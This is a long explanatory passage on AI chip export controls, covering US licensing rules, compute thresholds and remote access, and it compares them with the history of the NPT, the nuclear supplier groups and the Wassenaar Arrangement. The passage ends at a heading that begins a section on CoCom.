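# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement as Models for AI Export Controls

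## What export controls are and what they control in AI

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country only with a government licence. Governments publish control lists of the items that need a licence, each defined by technical parameters. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a chip used to train a chatbot can also be used to train a system that selects military targets.

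Since 2022, the United States and some of its partners have applied export controls to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Many writers propose a wider system modeled on one of two older arrangements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a binding bargain between states that have nuclear weapons and states that do not. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an informal group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and then each license their own exports. Whether either is a good model depends largely on what governments want to control and whom they want to keep it from.

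The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security goals, from sanctions, which single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. The American chip controls have features of both, because they define the goods by performance, as an export control does, but the countries by name.

### One shipment, step by step

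Suppose an American company agrees to sell 1,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The sale is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, five facts determine the seller's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

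The seller first looks for the chip on the American control list. AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Paragraphs a and b of the entry cover the chips themselves and date from the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), while paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. If the imagined chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, about the level of Nvidia's H200. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies by bit length to adjust for this. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers also has a TPP of 16,000, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the higher speed.

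At 16,000, the chip falls within the entry. Most goods are not on the list and go into a residual class called EAR99. BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification* notes that most American commercial exports need no licence. The seller classifies the product and is responsible for any mistake, but may ask BIS for a ruling.

The seller next checks the destination. For most listed items, this means consulting a chart of countries and reasons for control, where an "X" means that the export needs a licence. A few entries name their destinations directly. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on AI chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the passing of a controlled item to a user or country for which nobody licensed it. If the buyer had belonged to an American parent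 company, the seller could have reported the sale instead of applying for a licence. A seller should also check for licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for defined kinds of export, before filing anything.

The buyer's identity can matter more than its location. BIS keeps lists of people and firms that exporters may not deal with, and it also considers who owns the buyer. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), if the Malaysian operator's parent company is headquartered in China, officials begin with a presumption of denial, wherever the building is.

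The use of the chips also matters, and because a data centre rents them out, the seller has to ask who the tenants are. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is necessary, anywhere in the world, if the seller knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. For the imagined chip, that is 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 units. An operator with no other chips could therefore rent three quarters of this shipment to Chinese firms without exceeding that threshold, though it would still need the licence for Malaysia. The fifth fact is what else the buyer does. Activities such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons programme can rule out a customer whose purchase is harmless in itself.

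The seller applies for a licence, which officials can grant, refuse or grant with conditions. They have discretion, but the rules set the starting point. If the same chips were going to China, officials would review the application case by case only if the TPP was below 21,000, the memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the seller met a list of conditions. Above either limit, the presumption of denial would apply. A chip's specifications therefore affect both whether the seller needs a licence and how favourably officials review the application.

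American controls continue to apply to goods after they are exported under a licence. If the Malaysian operator later sells the chips to a firm in a third country, or takes on a large Chinese tenant, the question of whether a licence is needed arises again. The controls also cover some goods that have never been in the United States. Under what BIS calls the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under American law if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant built with them. This rule is very important for AI because most of the leading chips are made in Taiwan. A government whose companies supply no such essential inputs can control little beyond what leaves its own territory.

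### The two models side by side

Even with that reach, an American licence requirement denies a buyer very little if a foreign firm sells an equivalent chip without restriction, and it costs an American company the sale. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Casey (2023) of the US Congressional Research Service writes that coordination between countries makes controls more effective and reduces the cost to exporters who obey them. He cautions that there are few empirical studies of the cost and that their results are ambiguous.

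Governments have coordinated in different ways. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* describes the group's membership and how it works.

| | NPT | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty; a party may withdraw on three months' notice | Political commitment, which each member carries out through its own law |
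| Members | About 190 states, in two classes: those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others | 42 states, among them the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia |
| What is restricted | Nuclear weapons; also nuclear material and specially designed equipment, unless the material is under safeguards | Exports of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, software and technology on two agreed lists |
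| Who checks | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the states without nuclear weapons | No inspectors; members report certain transfers and refusals to one another |
| What states without the technology receive | A right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of disarmament talks | No promise; they may buy if a member grants the licence |
| How rules change | A majority of all parties, which must include every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board; then ratification | Consensus of all 42 members, normally at a yearly meeting |
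| Who stays outside | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal | Most of the world's states, including China, Israel and Singapore; also Taiwan |

Safeguards, in the nuclear column, are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

The NPT is not really an export-control agreement. Its export clause, a single sentence in Article III, paragraph 2, forbids the parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. The treaty does not list the equipment, so two separate supplier groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), do. A supplier group is a set of states that make a technology and agree informally on common export rules. SIPRI notes that such a group's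 guidelines and lists are "only politically rather than legally binding".

The nuclear system combines a treaty, the NPT, with supplier groups such as the NSG. Wassenaar is a supplier group with no treaty behind it, so its counterpart is the NSG rather than the NPT. People who call for "an NPT for AI" could mean the exchange of promises, the inspections, the suppliers' lists or all three, and some of these would be much harder to negotiate than others.

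Supplier groups decide by consensus, so any member can veto a proposal. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records that Russia used its veto in 2025 to block several additions to the Wassenaar lists. Such vetoes explain the interest in plurilateral controls, which several like-minded states adopt together without the whole group's consent. A small group might be enough to control AI chips if it included the right states. Wassenaar itself does not include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips.

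### What there is to control in AI

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run it). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is by far the easiest to govern, because large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical chips, anyone can measure a chip's performance, and a few firms dominate the steps in making chips. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. A government that wants to restrict AI can intervene at five points, which become less tangible from the factory to the finished model.

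Export controls also cover the machines that factories use to make chips. The most important of these print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. A few firms, mostly American, Japanese and Dutch, dominate several of the other steps in chipmaking. The machines are large, need constant service, and would take a rival years of engineering to copy. Withholding them works slowly because it limits the chips a country can make in future but does not affect those it already has.

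The chips are physical too, but they are small and easy to resell. A few companies design the leading ones (BIS's January 2026 rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples), and even fewer can manufacture them. Duplicating a chip requires a factory of the same class. Training a large model often takes thousands of chips, so smuggling in a single suitcase of them achieves little, though a network of front companies might obtain enough to make a substantial difference.

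Remote access means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without importing them. The customer buys computing time, which is not a physical good. Computing time has far more suppliers than chips do, since any operator with a large enough data centre can sell it. Nobody can copy it, and an hour that one customer uses is unavailable to others, so governments can measure how much is used. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described it as bringing the protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. Customs officers cannot check remote access, so the chip seller and the data-centre operator have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

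Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored as a file. Only a limited number of developers have the compute to produce the weights of a leading model, but anyone who obtains the file can supply perfect copies at almost no cost. The number of potential suppliers can go from one to thousands after a single leak or deliberate release. In January 2025 BIS created a control-list entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, and it removed the entry in November 2026. American rules mostly exempt published software and technology, which is reasonable because licensing cannot restrict access to something anyone can already download.

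Know-how is the hardest of the five to define. Casey quotes a 1977 definition by J. Fred Bucy, then president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who described technology as "the application of science to the manufacture of products and services", distinct from both the science and the products. In AI, this includes knowing how to run a chip factory with low defect rates and how to keep a training run stable across thousands of processors. Know-how is not physical, and many thousands of engineers each hold a part of it, which they take with them when they change jobs. It takes longer to copy than a file because somebody has to learn it. American law still tries to control it. When a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, BIS treats that as an export to the person's home country.

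The law treats all of this alike. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes the State Department as making "no legal distinction" between tangible and intangible transfers of controlled technology. Enforcement differs, as CSIS also observes, because officers can open a crate of chips at the border but have no equivalent check for a data transfer. This is a strong reason to concentrate on hardware, and governments mostly have. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is limited, because a given capability takes fewer chips as algorithms improve, and some dangerous specialised models need few to begin with. A fixed threshold will gradually stop matching the capabilities it was meant to control.

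### Technological monopoly and three aims

All these controls are meant to create or preserve a technological monopoly, which here means that one state, or a small group of states, holds a capability that others cannot get without its consent. Several companies can share the monopoly, and it need not cover every layer. For example, the Netherlands and its partners could have one in chipmaking machines while dozens of countries train models. States may want such a monopoly for at least three reasons, which official documents tend not to distinguish.

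One aim of export controls is to stay ahead of a rival. The January 2026 rule cites a need to maintain American "technological superiority", and one of its conditions caps shipments of a given chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. A proportional cap makes sense for preserving a lead, but it would be absurd in an agreement against the spread of weapons, because no one would permit selling bombs to a rival in proportion to domestic sales. A policy meant to preserve a lead can also tolerate some smuggling, since losing a few per cent of the chips shrinks the lead only slightly.

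States created the NPT for a different aim, which was to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Success depends on how many states have the weapon, so the rules must apply to allies as well as enemies. Leaks also matter more, because the material for one bomb is enough to create a new nuclear-armed state. Pursuing this aim in AI requires someone to decide which capability counts as the weapon, and a chip's total processing performance (TPP) does not determine this.

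The remaining aim is to keep a technology from dangerous private users, such as a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen. Wassenaar's purposes include denying arms and dual-use goods to terrorists. This aim is fairly manageable for chips, since few such groups could run a large data centre, but a single copy of a model's weights obtained by such a group is enough to defeat it. Export controls are also an odd tool for this purpose, because they do nothing about dangerous users in the developer's own country.

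One measure can serve several of these aims, and Casey's account suggests that American controls have always mixed security, foreign policy and economic motives. But SIPRI argues that controls which target particular states or serve purely strategic interests weaken the legitimacy of the shared ones. This is plausible, though hard to test. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and can share its aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has no comparable reason to help enforce a chip control designed to keep it behind.

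## From the American nuclear monopoly to the treaty and its supplier lists, 1943 to 1978

The first controls on nuclear technology were meant to preserve the American lead, and they applied to allies as well as rivals. The bargain in the NPT came 25 years later, after the United States had tried secrecy, offered to put the technology under international ownership, and begun to export it under supervision.

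### Secrecy, even from Britain

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in pursuing an atomic bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, it became the first state to decide to build one, in 1941, and showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later, the British could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, had outgrown theirs, and the Americans were now reluctant to share.

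Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill settled the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943. The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it unless both agreed. The restriction on sharing information was in effect an export control on knowledge, and it applied to the Soviet Union, their wartime ally.

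The partnership barely outlasted the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how the collaboration broke down. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan until both wished to stop. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister that called for "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee asked for help with plutonium production plants, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

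Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act forbade exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It classed as "restricted data" all data on making weapons, producing fissionable material (the material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction) and using that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act also barred the government from supplying fissionable material to any foreign state. McMahon's original bill had left room for some scientific exchange, but in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Brown notes that the title of the section on information soon changed from "Dissemination" to "Control".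 The act made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly", and the country tested its first bomb in October 1952. The McMahon Act was only part of the cause, since British officials had begun planning for plutonium production in September 1945, before the act passed, and Bevin clearly also wanted the bomb for status. The act did not stop the British programme, and it probably left the United States with less influence over it than a partner would have had.

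The United States was also less self-sufficient than the act implied, and its case shows that a state with a monopoly on a finished technology can still depend on others for an input. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain received half of all newly allocated uranium ore, and according to Arneson it stockpiled ore while the American programme ran short. Under a new deal between the two governments and Canada in January 1948, the Americans got most of the ore and the British got information in nine areas, which restored a little of the access that Congress had withdrawn.

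The Soviet Union had ended the monopoly before the British test. Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that it had set off a bomb. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that in 1945 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it would more likely take 20. As late as 1949, an intelligence report that Carl Robichaud cites in the magazine *Asterisk* gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

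Espionage partly explains how quickly the Soviet Union built a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, confessed to passing bomb secrets to Moscow, and Brown thinks this explains much of the Soviet success. Wu is more cautious, and quotes the observation that anything is easier to do a second time, even for someone who knows only that it can be done. After Hiroshima, no secrecy law could have hidden the fact that an atomic bomb could be built.

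### The offer to give up the monopoly

American officials had expected the monopoly to be short, and in 1946 they offered to give it up under certain conditions. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee to work out how. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led its technical advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

A power programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the rare isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants produce the uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. An inspector at an enrichment plant sees much the same machinery whether its owner wants reactor fuel or a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946, rejected inspection as the sole means of control because inspectors could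 not police rival nations that all ran such plants.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed putting the dangerous steps under an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on explosives. Nations would keep other research and the safer power reactors, under licence. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The advisers estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other states could use that year to respond, if necessary by going to war. The report proposed no formal penalties.

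Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan, announced on 14 June 1946, kept the international authority and added sanctions against any state that made or possessed a bomb. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the sanctions. Baruch thought the warning time might be as short as three months, too short for long debate. Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the sanctions as unworkable. The veto clause also reversed Washington's earlier position. It had insisted on a veto in the United Nations Charter so that nobody could send American troops to war without American consent.

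The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. States would first sign a ban and destroy their existing bombs within three months, and would then discuss how to check compliance. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before states agreed on any checks. The American plan put control first and left open when the United States would give up its weapons, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept control without a date for American disarmament.

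Moscow had several reasons to refuse. It would have had no veto over penalties imposed by a United Nations in which the Americans could count on a large majority. The authority's staff would have worked inside the Soviet Union, where they might have found military targets and signs of how weak the country was after the war. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than a month after the talks opened, which probably made its promise to disarm less convincing. Soviet scientists were also making progress on their own bomb.

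The veto got most of the attention, but it may not have decided the outcome. Wu mentions a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the authority take some decisions by majority vote, which the Americans did not explore. But Robichaud quotes Gromyko, writing decades later, as certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If so, Baruch's additions gave Moscow a convenient reason to refuse a plan it would have refused anyway. The United Nations commission approved the American approach on 31 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing because the plan needed Soviet consent. The talks ended in November 1949.

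### Atoms for Peace and its cost

By the end of 1953 three states had the bomb, and a policy of denial had failed to stop two of them. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that states with nuclear material instead contribute some of it to an international agency. His speech became known as "Atoms for Peace". Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* summarizes the agency's role as storing and protecting the material and applying it to farming, medicine and other peaceful uses. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993) describes the contributions as including weapons-grade uranium, so they would also have reduced the stock available for bombs.

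Congress had to change the law first. It had already loosened the McMahon Act slightly through *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the United States share some restricted data with other nations. *Public Law 703* (1954) replaced the old act and included a section on cooperation with other countries. The United States soon had cooperation agreements with 39 nations, according to an American statement to the conference on the new agency (in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents).

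Under this method, a supplier provided a reactor, fuel and training in return for the buyer's promise to use them peacefully and, increasingly, to let outsiders check. This gave suppliers leverage over states that relied on imported fuel, which they could lose by cheating, but not over states that built everything themselves. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, became the inspector. It can inspect plants and report violations, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the Security Council and individual states can act on what it finds.

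The trade was weak because it spread real capability in exchange for promises, and some early promises were vague. On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asia. Under the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture and trained the staff, India provided the site and labour, and both accepted that the reactor was for peaceful purposes only. The United States supplied the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium and its owner needs no enrichment plant.

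A reactor of this kind is also a good source of plutonium, because its operator can remove the fuel before too many of the isotopes that make plutonium harder to use in a bomb build up. Canadian experts told American diplomats that India had irradiated fuel lightly enough for this and could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to declassified papers that Firstpost describes. No IAEA inspectors monitored the reactor. The agency's safeguards did not exist when Canada sold it, according to Dawn, and the National Security Archive calls Canada's conditions "minimal".

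The two sides also disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. In the 1960s engineers in several countries hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals or release natural gas, and India held that such explosions were a peaceful use. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it did not accept this reading for plutonium made with American heavy water. India kept to its view and on 18 May 1974 set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. A State Department cable that day reviewed India's earlier statements and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here" (Schneider 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). India had said it was studying peaceful explosions and had never ruled them out.

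Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes. Indian scientists separated the plutonium and designed the device, but imports from Canada and the United States saved them years of work, and the contracts gave the suppliers no agreed ground for objecting. An official review quoted in Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* found "no sense of urgency" in Washington about whether India was preparing a test.

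### Negotiating the treaty

Diplomats had seen the general danger long before 1974. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Robichaud traces the warning to a secret Pentagon study that named eight countries likely to acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, including India, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany. Most were friends of the United States, so controls aimed only at enemies would have missed them.

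The idea of a treaty came from Ireland, a small country with no nuclear weapons programme. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that asked the states with nuclear weapons not to pass them on and the others not to acquire them. Those two requests later became Articles I and II of the treaty. Agreeing on the rest took almost seven more years, mostly because of West Germany.

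The United States was then discussing with its NATO allies a multilateral force, armed with nuclear weapons, that several members, including West Germany, would operate together. American officials saw it as a way to give allies a share in nuclear defence without bombs of their own, while Moscow saw it as a way for West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. The American draft treaty of August 1965 left room for a joint force because it forbade transfers of nuclear weapons only to the national control of a state without them. The Soviet draft of September forbade transfers even to allied units under joint command, and it had no provision for safeguards. According to the US State Department's history of the treaty, American officials stressed that they would keep a veto over any use of their weapons, and the Soviet side answered that a veto was no guarantee against their spread.

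Private talks in the autumn of 1966 produced a compromise that depended partly on what the text left out. Article I forbids a nuclear state to transfer weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". That ruled out a jointly owned force, which was never created. The article does not mention stationing weapons abroad. American officials told their allies that the treaty would therefore permit nuclear planning within NATO and the deployment of American-controlled weapons on allied soil. They shared these interpretations with Moscow, which did not challenge them. On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet governments submitted separate but identical drafts.

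*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The drafting history fits this argument well. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop short of building a bomb, while the NPT let both superpowers keep their weapons and required states without them not to acquire any.

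Those states had less influence over the text, but they got some changes. Their industries feared a commercial disadvantage, because only countries without nuclear weapons would have to admit inspectors. In December 1967 the United States offered to open its civilian plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain followed. Belgium, Italy, West Germany and their partners wanted to keep their existing regional inspection system, so the final text lets states conclude safeguards agreements as a group. Most of the non-nuclear states also demanded a commitment to disarm, which became Article VI. They also asked for protection against nuclear threats, which the three sponsors addressed outside the treaty through a Security Council resolution and their own declarations.

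The General Assembly endorsed the treaty text on 12 June 1968. According to the IAEA, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and 21 states abstained, including India, France, Brazil and Argentina. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

### Who gives what to whom

The text that UNODA publishes has eleven articles. Seven of them contain most of the exchange.

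| Article | Whose duty or right | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons | Not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone; not to help a state without them to make or acquire them |
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or seek help in making them |
| III | Paragraph 1: states without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 2: all parties | To accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; to export nuclear material and special equipment to such states only under safeguards |
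| IV | All parties | A right to peaceful nuclear energy; a duty to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| IX | Every state | Any may join; those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states |
| X | All parties | A right to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten a party's supreme interests; a vote on the treaty's duration after 25 years |

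A state that renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty received civilian technology, the promise of disarmament talks, and the same renunciation from its neighbours. For many governments, the neighbours' renunciation probably mattered more than the other two. Sweden, for example, had less reason to want a bomb if West Germany could not have one.

The treaty defines one half of the bargain more precisely than the other. Under Article III, the original parties had to begin negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within another 18 months. Article VI has no timetable and no inspectors. It asks for good-faith talks on disarmament and applies the phrase "at an early date" only to ending the arms race, so a nuclear state can claim to comply for decades while keeping its arsenal. According to the State Department,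 Article VI drew more criticism than any other part of the treaty at the 1985 review conference.

Article II bars member states without nuclear weapons from acquiring "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so they could not justify a test by calling it peaceful, as India did in 1974. Under Article V, they could instead ask a nuclear-weapon state to carry out a peaceful explosion for them, at a price that excluded research costs. India never signed the treaty, so these terms did not bind it.

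Article X called for the parties to decide once, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, how long it would last. On 11 May 1995 they decided that it should continue indefinitely. The parties may also hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working, but its survival does not depend on these conferences.

### The cut-off date and India's objection

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any of the five can block an amendment to add another. A state that tests later can join only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

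India objected that the treaty gave a permanent privilege to the states that happened to have tested first. China had fought a border war with India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty would let China keep its weapons while India gave up the option of building its own. Indian diplomats also complained that the text restricted the spread of weapons to new states but didn't limit how many the existing five could build. They wanted the same treaty to commit the nuclear states to real steps towards disarmament.

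The treaty needed a fixed date because admitting any state with a bomb to the privileged class would have rewarded governments for testing one. The drafters set the date 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so nobody could qualify with a hurried test. This practical reason does not make the result fair, and supporters mostly defended the inequality as temporary, with Article VI as the way out. That defense weakens the longer the five keep their weapons. A similar rule for AI would have to freeze a list of privileged developers at some date, and every country that narrowly missed it could make India's complaint.

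### How lists made the export rule work

A customs officer cannot apply Article III, paragraph 2, as written, because "especially designed or prepared" does not identify any specific machines. Each exporter could have interpreted it differently, and the one with the loosest interpretation would have won the most orders.

In 1971 a group of supplier governments began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered. The Zangger Committee's list appeared in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The committee had already been at work for three years when India conducted its test, though Robichaud counts the list among the responses to that test. The list included reactors above a small size and heavy water in quantity, the two kinds of goods India had imported.

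India's test led to a second group. France, a major exporter, was outside the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the NPT. The main suppliers, including France, began to meet in London, and this "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its first guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, adopted the trigger list and added conditions. A buyer's government had to promise formally not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device, which closed the gap that India had used. The government also had to protect the material against theft. If the buyer used imported technology to copy certain plants, the copies also came under safeguards. The suppliers agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to anyone.

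Suppose that in 1978 a power company in Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, ordered a reactor vessel from a West German manufacturer. A reactor vessel is the thick steel container that holds the core. The list covered the vessel if the manufacturer had specially designed or prepared it to contain a reactor core and withstand the coolant's pressure. A vessel of similar steel for an oil refinery would have been exempt. Because the test depends on what the item is for, applying it takes an engineer's judgement, which checking a chip's TPP does not.

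Since the vessel was on the list, the manufacturer needed an export licence. Before granting it, the West German government would have sought assurances from the Brazilian government rather than the power company. Brazil would have promised not to use the reactor for explosives, to accept IAEA safeguards on it, and to resell the vessel only on the same terms. It would then have made an agreement with the IAEA covering the reactor.

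Exporting the reactor vessel, a single large and recognisable object, opens the whole plant to inspection for as long as it runs. The inspectors pay little attention to the vessel itself, because its steel cannot be made into a nuclear explosive, and follow the nuclear material instead. They count the fuel assemblies that arrive, put seals and cameras wherever fuel could be removed, and count the assemblies again when the operator moves them to the storage pool. From the reactor's power and running time they can estimate how much plutonium the spent fuel contains. If the operator's records and the inspectors' count differ and nobody can explain the gap, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council.

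AI chips have no equivalent of this last stage. A licence can identify the chips and the buyer, but a training run leaves nothing that inspectors could count as they count fuel assemblies, at least without new monitoring technology.

The lists also left a gap. Safeguards covered all peaceful nuclear material in a country that was party to the NPT, but in a non-party such as Brazil in the example, they covered only the imported reactor and whatever passed through it. The government could build another plant next door with no inspectors. The treaty's first review conference, in 1975, urged suppliers to require safeguards on all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. The 1978 guidelines did not include this requirement, and suppliers closed the gap only in the 1990s.

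### Do the lists breach the right to peaceful technology?

Many developing countries in the treaty regarded the suppliers' lists as a breach of Article IV, which calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" and applies it "without discrimination". In their view, Article III made safeguards the condition for access, and a country that had accepted inspectors at all its nuclear facilities had satisfied it. The London suppliers had then met in private, without consulting their customers, and added a further condition by restricting exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants even to countries in good standing. France, which had not joined the treaty, had helped write the new rules. The developing countries also had a practical grievance. Until suppliers demanded full safeguards from everyone, a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor and open only that reactor to inspection,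 while a party had to open all its nuclear facilities. Yet the 1975 conference had concluded that joining the treaty should make nuclear assistance easier to get.

The suppliers replied that, under the same article, the right applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it cannot cover technology that a country wants for a weapon. They also distinguished a right to develop nuclear energy from a right to buy any particular plant. Article IV provides for the fullest "possible" exchange, and exporters took "possible" to mean they had some discretion. Their strongest practical argument concerned enrichment and reprocessing. A safeguarded enrichment plant is lawful, but a country that has one can withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice and keep the machines. Inspectors can report that a government has diverted material, but they cannot lengthen the time it then needs to build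 a bomb.

The original trigger list seems easy to defend, because Article III, paragraph 2, requires a list of this kind and nearly everything on it remained for sale under safeguards. The restraint on exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants is harder to reconcile with the text. The treaty does not single out these plants, and under Article III, paragraph 3, safeguards should avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. The suppliers had a good security reason for the restraint, but they added it after the other side of the bargain had signed the treaty.

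The treaty provides no court to settle the matter. In practice, the suppliers' interpretation of it has governed the trade because they own the goods. A country they refuse to supply can protest at the next review conference, look for a seller outside the group, or try to build the plant itself.

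## CoCom and the control of computers, 1949 to 1994

Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate their restrictions on trade with the communist states. They kept it secret until 1953 and, unlike nuclear suppliers, had no treaty to cite when they refused a sale, but the committee lasted 44 years. CoCom is a closer precedent for the AI chip controls than the NPT is, because its purpose was to keep a military rival behind. Some of its longest arguments were about computers.

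### A veto but no treaty

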